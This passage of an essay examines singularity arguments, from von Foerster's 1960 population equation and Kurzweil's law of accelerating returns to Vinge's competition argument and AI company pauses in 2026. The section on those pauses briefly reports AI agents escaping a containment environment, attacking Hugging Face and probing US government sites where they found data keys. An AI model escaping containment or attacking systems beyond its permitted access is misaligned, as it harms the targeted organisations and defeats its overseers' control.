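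The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. Von Foerster chose the exact day, his birthday, as a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), which reproduces part of a news report from *Science*, quotes the *New York Times* of 1960 on how he looked near the centre of that range for a convenient date and found a Friday the thirteenth.

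Even the margin of five and a half years may be too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the formula, notes that a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well if the exponent is changed from 0.99 to 1.17. A hyperbola becomes infinite at a definite date, but data from long before that date may not determine it well.

The formula also becomes absurd before it becomes infinite. Demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the formula requires it to do so from about May 2025. That date uses a doubling time of 0.50 times the years remaining, which follows from the paper's equation, although the paper gives the figure as 0.445. The paper said that people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". However, one day before the singularity, the formula gives about 62 trillion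 people, or one for every two square metres of land, which is still enough room to stand.

The formula also fails when run backwards. By the paper's own calculation, it puts a population of one, a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

### Why the fit broke

The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but that took about thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation's projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. For much of that time, the population was larger than the formula predicted. Umpleby, who studied the equation for years, includes his own 1987 article, *World Population: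 Still Ahead of Schedule*, in a list of follow-up papers. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

The growth rate departed from the formula long before the total did. The formula's percentage growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.8% in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, and by the late 1970s it was lower than the formula's. The total stayed close to the curve for another fifteen years or so only because it had started out above it. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether growth is still hyperbolic, because the total can stay close to the curve for many years after the mechanism has failed.

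The rate fell because people had fewer children. In 1960, Hart writes, there were 32 births a year for every thousand people, and women had five children on average. By 2026 those figures had fallen to 16 and 2.2. The population took 48 years to double from two to four billion and another 48 to reach eight billion, so the doubling time had stopped shrinking. Hart calls this slowing down to "merely exponential growth". Growth has slowed further since, and the population is expected to peak at about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

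Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation doesn't allow for this, but the paper ends by proposing it. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought society would need a "peoplo-stat", which would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 value and family size to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Over the next sixty years people made almost exactly these cuts, mostly without any such control.

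When the predicted date arrived, commentators disagreed about what the equation's failure showed. Slashdot reports that the economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science*, called it a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed parameters was hopeless for a system that adapts, and that people should act before the planet's limits forced a change.

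The paper supports Rocha up to a point. Its forecast is conditional, and the condition is in the subtitle. *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*, by the same authors, answered the paper's critics in 1962. A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast says what will happen. The population of 2026 refutes the forecast that newspapers took from the paper but not the projection, since growth did not continue as before. But Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who treats a good fit over two thousand years as evidence that the next sixty will follow the same curve.

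### Population and technology

Von Foerster's group had a formula that fitted and only a loose story about coalitions to explain it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a more exact mechanism in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Sandberg sets out a simple version with three assumptions:

- Output depends on technology and labour, with diminishing returns to labour because the amount of land is fixed.
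- Whenever output per person rises above subsistence, the population grows until it is back at subsistence.
- Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, since more people have more ideas and each idea can be used by everyone.

The second assumption is that population depends on technology. If doubling technology lets the land support twice as many people, for example, the two grow at the same percentage rate. The third assumption makes that rate proportional to population. The number of people added each year is then proportional to the square of the population, so φ = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve.

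Kremer also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the fit. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger populations should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived. He found that the Old World was ahead, as expected, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, the people had died out. The theory passed a test it could have failed, though five cases make a small sample and the regions differed in much besides population.

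The mechanism also explains the break, because it works only while extra output leads to extra people. Once richer parents choose to have fewer children, technology can keep improving without a matching rise in the number of people who have ideas. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth rises with income at first and then falls.

*1960* (Alexander 2019), an essay on the equation, describes this as the cancellation of a singularity. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the lost link, because a society could then turn money into researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated. Francis Heylighen, whom Sandberg cites, thinks the loop never quite broke, because parents who have fewer children invest more in each, and those children contribute more to technology. Something like this may be true, but world population is no longer evidence for it, so a defender would have to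 show the acceleration in some other quantity.

Growth can also become explosive with a fixed population. In another model that Sandberg describes, new technology comes from existing technology and from capital (machines and buildings). Neither has to feed back strongly enough to cause an explosion alone, because the two grow together. If each has an exponent of 0.6, for example, the sum is 1.2, which is above 1, so the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

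### Two types of growth explosion

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two possible meanings of explosive growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A Type I explosion occurs in a model where machines take over every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving at a steady percentage rate. Output is proportional to the number of machines multiplied by the level of technology. Part of the output goes into building more machines, and because technology is improving, each machine adds more than the last one did. The growth rate itself therefore grows exponentially.

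Suppose growth starts at 2% a year and this rate rises by 2% of itself each year. After 50 years, the economy is 5.6 times its original size and growing at about 5%. After 100 years, it is nearly 600 times its original size and growing at 15%. After 200 years, it is growing at 109% and the multiple has 24 digits, but the multiple is still finite, as it is in every later year.

A Type II explosion can occur when machines take over research as well. Existing knowledge then produces new knowledge without human researchers, and if φ is above 1 in that process, the result is a finite-time singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones don't predict this. They stress that tasks which are essential and hard to improve may hold back everything else, which is similar to Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

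In a Type I explosion, the equations never stop working. Someone living through one would see growth get faster every year and might fairly call the whole period a singularity, but could not point to the day it happened. Kurzweil describes this type of explosion when he claims that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

Type I growth avoids infinity but still becomes unrealistic eventually, because a real economy would run out of energy or materials long before its size reached 24 digits. The distinction between the two types matters most for evidence. Both give a rising growth rate over the period when either could describe an economy, so telling them apart requires measuring how fast the rate rises.

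### A date for a change of regime

The predicted date of a singularity might still mean something even if nothing becomes infinite. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study crashes and ruptures using methods from physics, argued in 2001 that world population and several economic indices had grown faster than exponentially, and that both pointed to a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. They did not expect anything to become infinite. In a passage Sandberg quotes, they write that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

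A spinning coin, for example, wobbles faster and faster as it settles onto a table. In an idealised model, the rate of wobbling becomes infinite at a finite time. A real coin never wobbles infinitely fast, but it does stop at about the time the model gives.

Sandberg describes a model of society with a similar feature, by Rein Taagepera, which links population, technology and nonrenewable resources. Growth is hyperbolic at first but never becomes infinite. It turns into decline if resources run short first, continues as before for a while if recycling catches up first, and changes to another fast but finite form if the population becomes very large first. The switch from one mode to another may be very quick.

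Johansen and Sornette's claim that the regime will change by the singular date is certain for any real quantity on a hyperbolic curve, because the quantity can't become infinite and must leave the curve before then. This leaves open whether it will collapse, level off or start growing in some new way. Their real prediction is that the change will be abrupt and will come near the date.

World population is a poor example of that. Its percentage growth rate began to fall in the 1960s, some sixty years before von Foerster's date, but so gradually that the total stayed near the curve for decades. The rate had been falling for over thirty years when Johansen and Sornette published their own date. If this slowdown counts as the change of regime, then any departure from the curve, at any time, would confirm the theory.

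### What the mathematics can lend

Vinge listed Johansen and Sornette's paper in the references to his 2005 talk, noting that they came upon "strangeness in the near future, but from a very different direction". His own singularity does not require anything to become infinite. In his 1998 replies, he said that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. He liked the alternative name "the transcendence" because it avoided that suggestion, but worried that it sounded religious.

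Models that do contain an infinity don't support Vinge's claim, because a hyperbolic curve fitted to population or economic output is not evidence about minds.

The mathematics is more useful to people who claim that growth will run away. It provides an exact condition, that φ must be above 1, and to apply it they have to specify which quantity x is. They can't use it to work out whether φ will stay above 1, because that depends on things like how many children people want or how hard the next discovery is.

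A singularity in a model also doesn't show that the future is unknowable. The 1960 formula gives no real number for the population on 1 December 2026, because it has to raise a negative number to the power 0.99. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day, and demographers who tracked birth rates had forecast the figure closely years earlier.

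## Is the singularity supposed to be inevitable?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny". People who say such things may be relying on any of four claims, which are easy to run together:

- Earlier causes fix every event, including this one.
- Technology develops by its own logic, and society has to follow.
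- History obeys a law of progress.
- Competition makes it unlikely that anyone will hold back.

Only the claim about competition is an ordinary prediction. It is about what companies and governments will probably do, and people can check it by watching them.

### Determinism and fatalism

Causal determinism is the view that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If this is true, a singularity is already either certain or impossible. But determinism alone doesn't settle which, because earlier events would have caused a treaty that stopped AI research just as much as a race that sped it up.

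Causal determinism is different from fatalism, the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does. Suppose earlier causes make it certain that governments will ban large AI training runs in 2030 and that the ban will work. Then it is also certain that nobody will build superintelligence in 2031, but only because governments acted. Causal determinism therefore gives no reason to think restraint is pointless.

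### Does technology follow its own logic?

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate technological determinism in his 1967 article *Do Machines Make History?* He started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill, because each invention needs knowledge, materials and skills that earlier ones supplied. As evidence, he cited how often inventors in different places make the same discovery at about the same time, and how hardly anyone invents something far ahead of their time.

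This is an argument about the order of inventions. It may explain why nobody could have built an intelligent machine before there were fast computers, but it doesn't show that people with fast computers must go on to build one. Heilbroner also limited his claim to a particular period of history, in which capitalism had set technical change free while the institutions that might guide it were still weak. If those institutions became stronger, technology would determine less of what happens in society.

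In a 1990 article on Marx, the political scientist Bruce Bimber found that writers used "technological determinism" for three different views. Some meant that a society had come to value efficiency above everything else. Others meant that technology has effects nobody intended. The third view, the only one Bimber thought deserved the name, is that the laws of nature and the current state of technology leave society just one possible course, whatever people want. By this definition, many people who call the singularity inevitable are not technological determinists. If a singularity will come because people are competitive, people's wishes are part of the cause.

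*War and Technology* (2016), by the historian Alex Roland, instead holds that a new technology creates possibilities and people decide whether to pursue them. People also decide whether to fund the research that makes the technology possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* adopts this view but still finds some value in deterministic thinking, because it draws attention to physical limits, such as energy, that will apply whatever people decide.

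### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil argues that the singularity is inevitable because of a law of progress. He states it most fully in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and more briefly in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns begins with positive feedback. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers used those computers to design better ones. Growth from any one method follows an S-shaped curve. It is slow at first, then rapid, and then levels off as the method approaches its limits. By that time people are already investing in a successor. In the 1950s, for example, manufacturers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. By about 1960, transistors already had a market in portable radios, and they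 replaced tubes. Kurzweil holds that growth across the whole series of S-curves remains exponential, even though each curve levels off.

Kurzweil describes a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving computing as it gets cheaper, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 without ending the wider trend.

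Kurzweil then extends the law to everything that evolves. Simple cells took billions of years to appear, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early tools took tens of thousands of years to spread, the printing press about a century, and mobile phones a few years. He concludes that technology continues biological evolution by faster means. He later extended the law to the whole universe.

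Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the first hundred years' worth will take only 25 years. Both figures follow if progress runs throughout each decade at the rate it should reach only at the decade's end. Ten years at double the 2000 rate, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first hundred years' worth takes about 30 years, and the century produces about 15,000 years' worth.

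A more serious difficulty is that "progress" has no unit. Anyone can measure calculations per second per dollar, but to measure the rate of progress in general, someone has to decide which events count as major changes, and people know recent events in more detail than ancient ones. Kurzweil says that evolution increases "order", meaning information that fits a purpose. But there is no obvious scale for comparing how well a bacterium fits its purpose with how well a telephone does.

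His list of milestones also follows only the line of descent that led to people and their machines. Bacteria have been evolving for about four billion years, and Vinge remarked in his 1996 essay that their kingdom has been stable for a very long time and seems unlikely ever to pass its limits. If every evolutionary process accelerates, it is hard to see why bacterial evolution hasn't.

### Henry Adams's dates

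The American historian Henry Adams proposed a similar law a century earlier. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, describes how Adams used the doubling of coal extraction in the nineteenth century to measure technological progress, and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it in 1904. He later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

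Adams got his dates from a rule he set out in a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*. The rule is that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the phase before it. He took the mechanical phase to run from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and the one after it about four. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

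The rule can't be a law of nature, because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so someone who counted in months would give the electrical phase 60 months, or five years, instead of 17 years.

The growth rate of coal output didn't last either. World output doubled about every fifteen years between 1840 and 1900. If that had continued, output in 2020 would have been about 250 times its 1900 level, but it was about ten times that level.

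### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people who claim to have found laws of history have usually found only trends. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, and anyone can test it on new cases. A trend is what happened in a particular place over a particular period. It may depend on conditions that nobody has noticed, and it stops when they change. Popper warned that a trend such as population growth could last thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of the world's population began to fall in the decade after the book appeared.

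He also argued that nobody can discover a law by watching a single process. You can't learn that a caterpillar will turn into a butterfly by observing only that caterpillar, however carefully. You know it will because you have seen others change. Life on earth has evolved once, as far as anyone knows, and human technology has developed once. By this argument, Kurzweil's longest curve can't establish a law, because it describes a single process.

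Kurzweil supports the curve with an explanation of why progress should speed up. Popper accepted that people can explain trends, but an explained trend still lasts only as long as the conditions in its explanation. Kurzweil's conditions are that better tools help to make still better tools, that people keep investing, and that a new method is available when the old one reaches its limits. He thinks the resources for this are "relatively unbounded". That may be so, but it's an empirical claim about each technology, and it has failed for some. In the discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, one participant gives transport as an example of rapid progress followed by decades of stagnation. Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003, was faster than the airliners that replaced it.

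Kurzweil could answer that transport is not an information technology, and he does sometimes limit his figures to "information-based technologies". That restriction makes his claim easier to defend, but the claim is then no longer a law of all evolution and can't support the idea that history as a whole is heading for a singularity.

The law also needs a time limit before anything could refute it. If a method levels off and no successor appears for thirty years, a believer can say the successor is late. Kurzweil writes that crises such as asteroid impacts, which increase chaos for a time, end up deepening the order that evolution creates, so on his account a disaster would not count against the law either.

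Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could state a future discovery would already have made it. Popper applied this argument to machines that make predictions as well as to people, so a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either. He still allowed conditional social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow from a shortage.

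### Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011 Kurzweil answered criticism from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves. They doubted that computers would soon exceed human intelligence, and objected that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law. The best argument in his reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict where one molecule will go, but we can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas very accurately. Similarly, he says, nobody can predict which research project will succeed, but the overall price and performance of computers follow a predictable path.

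This is a good reply to Popper's argument about knowledge, because we can forecast that somebody will find a way to make computing cheaper without knowing what they will discover. For example, in 2001 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to replace ordinary chips. It didn't, but engineers found other ways to make progress, such as moving AI work to graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Kurzweil was still broadly right that progress would continue after the old method slowed, though he was wrong about what would replace it.

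The comparison with thermodynamics gives less support for calling the trend a law. Thermodynamics works because a gas contains an enormous number of similar molecules that move almost independently, and because physicists can repeat the experiment with other gases. Kurzweil's computing curve covers five technologies, and the people who developed them watched one another. Kurzweil reports that Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, saw Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals". If chip makers kept to the schedule partly because they expected their competitors to, the curve was steady partly for a reason that doesn't apply to gas molecules.

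An accurate forecast of computing power would also not tell us whether a singularity will follow. That depends on what people can do with the computers and what they choose to do with them, and we can't infer either from the price curve.

### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge's case for inevitability mostly concerns those choices. According to Fisher and Severini, his 1983 article was the first published statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. He claimed there to be surer of the event than of the technical process behind it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Ten years later he added an argument from competition. Set out in steps, it runs:

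1. Technology is able to produce superhuman intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. Anyone who forbids an advance merely ensures that someone else will get it first.
4. So progress will continue, even if every government understands the danger and is terrified of it.
5. So the singularity will happen.

The "if" in Vinge's slogan applies to the first step of the argument, and he took seriously the possibility that this step was false. He mentions a minority of researchers who suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain, and there might never be a singularity.

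The weakest point is the move from step 3 to step 4, because step 3 is about one country or company that holds back while others don't, whereas step 4 is about all governments together. If they all enforced a ban, only cheats could be the "someone else". So Vinge also has to assume that cheats could make real progress without being caught. This was more plausible for the small research projects he had in mind in 1993 than for AI systems that need huge data centres. A proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on that difference. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two countries don't trust each other.

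There is also a problem with the last step. Vinge says that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, the first country to build one would not gain an advantage over its rivals, because it couldn't control the machine. A government that agreed with Vinge would have a strong reason to stop just before building one. Vinge's best answer is that perhaps nobody will know when they have reached that point. In his 1998 replies he imagined two states, each convinced that final victory would go to whoever reached superintelligence first, taking bigger risks as the race came down to its last hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

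Vinge calls the singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, and immediately adds that people still have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and can make it less harmful. These claims are consistent, just as a birth may be certain to happen within days while much still depends on whether a doctor is present.

Vinge's claim that people can choose safer initial conditions is hard to reconcile with his argument about safety rules. He argues that any machine with rules strict enough to make it safe would be less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. If competition is that powerful, people have little freedom to choose safer initial conditions. But if they can choose a safer machine even though it is less able, they may also be free to delay building one.

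By 1998 Vinge was less definite. He agreed with Bostrom that the singularity was one possible scenario among several, and called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario". Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge admitted that he wanted to say "Yes, yes!" But he noted that it is persuasive to tell people something is both good and bound to happen, and that many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true. He added that both claims are sometimes true, and that people must watch what happens.

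### Strong and weak transformationalists

Fisher and Severini use "transformationalists" for people who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society. They count Vinge and Kurzweil among the strong transformationalists, who think the change is inevitable, and Bostrom among the weak ones, who think it is likely. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a posthuman future depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold, but that no one could guarantee either in advance.

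They call the strong position teleological, meaning that it treats history as moving towards a goal. This is fair to Kurzweil, who writes about the "purpose" of technological change. It's less fair to Vinge's 1993 argument that people will each pursue an advantage and bring about an outcome many of them feared. That argument could be wrong about how people behave, but it doesn't assume that history has a goal.

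Fisher and Severini also argue that disputes between transformationalists and sceptics are mainly philosophical and depend on three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology usually takes. They are right that knowing how a present-day AI system works doesn't settle these questions. But researchers can gather evidence on Bostrom's two conditions by measuring whether a trend is continuing and testing what machines can do. The strong position is harder to test, because a singularity that hasn't happened yet could still happen later.

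They add that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to Chalmers's intelligence explosion and speed explosion. If they are right, people who say a singularity is inevitable may help bring it about.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Why do we need social singularity?* uses an example from the sociologist Robert Merton to explain how merely expecting a singularity could cause an upheaval, or "social singularity". If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A government that believes its rival will build superintelligence whatever happens has a reason to hurry. When the rival sees this, it has a reason to hurry too.

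Expecting a singularity can also help prevent it. Frightened voters may demand restrictions, workers may resist new systems, and companies may delay them. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes many accounts of AI's future for including only the feedback that makes things worse and leaving out resistance. One model it discusses, in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a singularity, assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Chalmers made a similar assumption with his phrase "absent defeaters". Such assumptions are legitimate in a conditional prediction, but it is a mistake to drop the condition and call the result inevitable.

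Unlike a forecast of a solar eclipse, a forecast of a singularity can affect whether the event happens, because it reaches the people whose decisions will determine the outcome. Nobody has shown whether such forecasts generally do more to hasten a singularity or to hinder it. The answer probably depends on whether the people who hear them think others can be persuaded to stop working toward it.

### Cases of restraint

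People have sometimes decided not to use a technology. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers generally complied, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with safety rules. Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Since scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries have banned the cloning of human babies, and no case has been confirmed.

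Neither case is a strong test of Vinge's argument. The biologists' halt lasted only months, and a country gains little power from having cloned babies. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because they could offer a military advantage. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty that bans them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which supports Vinge's suspicion that someone will go on after others have stopped. But most of the countries that could have built such weapons seem not to have, even though the treaty had no system of inspections. A ban can greatly limit a technology even if some countries break it, but that would help little if a single superintelligence were enough to cause a singularity.

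### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two of the leading AI companies held back some of their own work, and OpenAI did so twice. Its earlier pause followed a cyberattack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. The pause applied to only some of the company's training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

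In late September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had just disclosed several incidents on US government websites. In one, its agents had found keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

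Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, delayed its next model without an incident prompting it to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a point in its normal cycle when it had other uses for its computers.

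These pauses refute the crudest form of the competition argument, that no competitor will ever give up any advantage. They don't refute Vinge's weaker claim that progress would continue, because both companies meant to resume and Anthropic continued its research during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, to estimate that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. One likely reason is that a later training run can use what researchers have learned in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect, and nobody can check the estimate directly because it concerns machines that don't yet exist.

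A legal waiting period might achieve more. Amodei proposes requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff. Restraint can therefore affect timing, but these delays are short compared with the decades that separate many forecasts of a singularity.

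Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes a position close to Vinge's. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he thinks the risk of disaster depends on what builders and governments choose to do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Unlike Vinge, he thinks competition can favour safety. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account needs support from outsiders.

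RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses invented figures to explain why a worried company might keep developing AI. Suppose the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If it stopped alone, it would lower the chance from 80% to 60%. But if all the companies could wait until the chance was, say, 95%, each would prefer to do so. Competition makes restraint hard only while the companies can't rely on each other to wait.

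Many people inside the companies seem to see the problem this way. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The response from governments has been mixed. That same week in September, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on the dangers of AI, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

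The AI Futures Project accepts part of the case for inevitability. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. By December, Lifland was arguing for an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have development resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible. An agreement that held until 2040 would be a much harder test for Vinge's argument than a company's six-week delay. If China and the United States both kept to it for fourteen years, and inspectors could confirm this, then competition would not have had the effect he said it must.

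## Which versions make claims about mind or the cosmos?

Good argued from what machines might design, and Vinge mainly from how people compete. Neither needed a theory of what a mind is or where the universe is heading. Ray Kurzweil, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that the growth of intelligence is part of the basic order of the universe.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

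Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to what holds and processes information.

| Epoch | Kurzweil's name for it | What holds the information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics and Chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2 | Biology and DNA | DNA |
| 3 | Brains | Patterns of nerve cells |
| 4 | Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
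| 5 | The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence | Brains and machines together |
| 6 | The Universe Wakes Up | Matter and energy everywhere |

Kurzweil told Big Think that people are living in an advanced stage of the fourth epoch. The fifth begins with the singularity, which he dates to 2045. He expects people to merge with machine intelligence then, partly by putting it inside their bodies and brains. In the sixth, he expects intelligence to spread from the earth and reorganise matter and energy for computing until it fills the universe. Kurzweil kept the six-epoch scheme in his 2024 sequel, as Krohn describes in *The Six Epochs of Intelligence Evolution* (2025).

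He doesn't expect anything to become infinite. In the book's *Epilogue*, he estimates that the universe could support about 10^90 calculations per second, roughly 10^64 times his figure for all human brains together. The estimate is physical, and the spread of computing machines from star to star is a very long-range forecast. That forecast may be too ambitious. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, some galaxies are already so far away that nothing leaving the earth today could reach them, even at the speed of light. If the acceleration continues, intelligence from the earth can fill only part of the universe.

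Kurzweil also thinks that humans are probably alone in the universe. He argues that a civilisation that develops simple machines needs only a few more centuries before it starts to spread through space, and astronomers have seen no sign of one doing so. If they found a million-year-old technological civilisation that had not spread, that would count against his view, because his sequence of epochs would have failed in the only other known case.

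Kurzweil's claims become metaphysical when he explains what the epochs are for. In *The Intelligent Universe* (2002), he describes a universe arranged "in an exquisitely specific way" to let humans evolve. In the *Epilogue*, he rejects the common view that science keeps reducing humanity's importance, and concludes that "we are central, after all". If machines from Earth did fill the galaxy one day, that would show that intelligence could spread, but not that the universe exists to produce it.

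### Patternism and uploading

Kurzweil calls his view of persons "patternism". The body constantly replaces its matter, so he thinks a person must be the pattern that persists, much as a stream keeps its shape around a rock while the water changes. If that is right, a person could survive "uploading", the transfer of the brain's pattern to a computer.

Kurzweil himself raised a difficulty with this in a contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002). If someone made a perfect copy of him and then destroyed the original, his friends might not notice, but he thinks it would still be the end of him. Replacing his parts gradually would have the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one, so that too seems to be the end of him. But his body replaces its parts all the time, so he asks whether someone else is constantly taking his place.

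Chalmers asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. To answer the first question, he imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with circuits that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying they are conscious. If the finished upload is not conscious, either consciousness vanished when a single neuron was replaced, or it faded while the person sincerely reported no change. Chalmers finds both unlikely and concludes that a good enough upload would be conscious. He admits that both are logically possible and that nobody has a "consciousness meter" to settle the matter. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological can accept one of the outcomes he finds unlikely.

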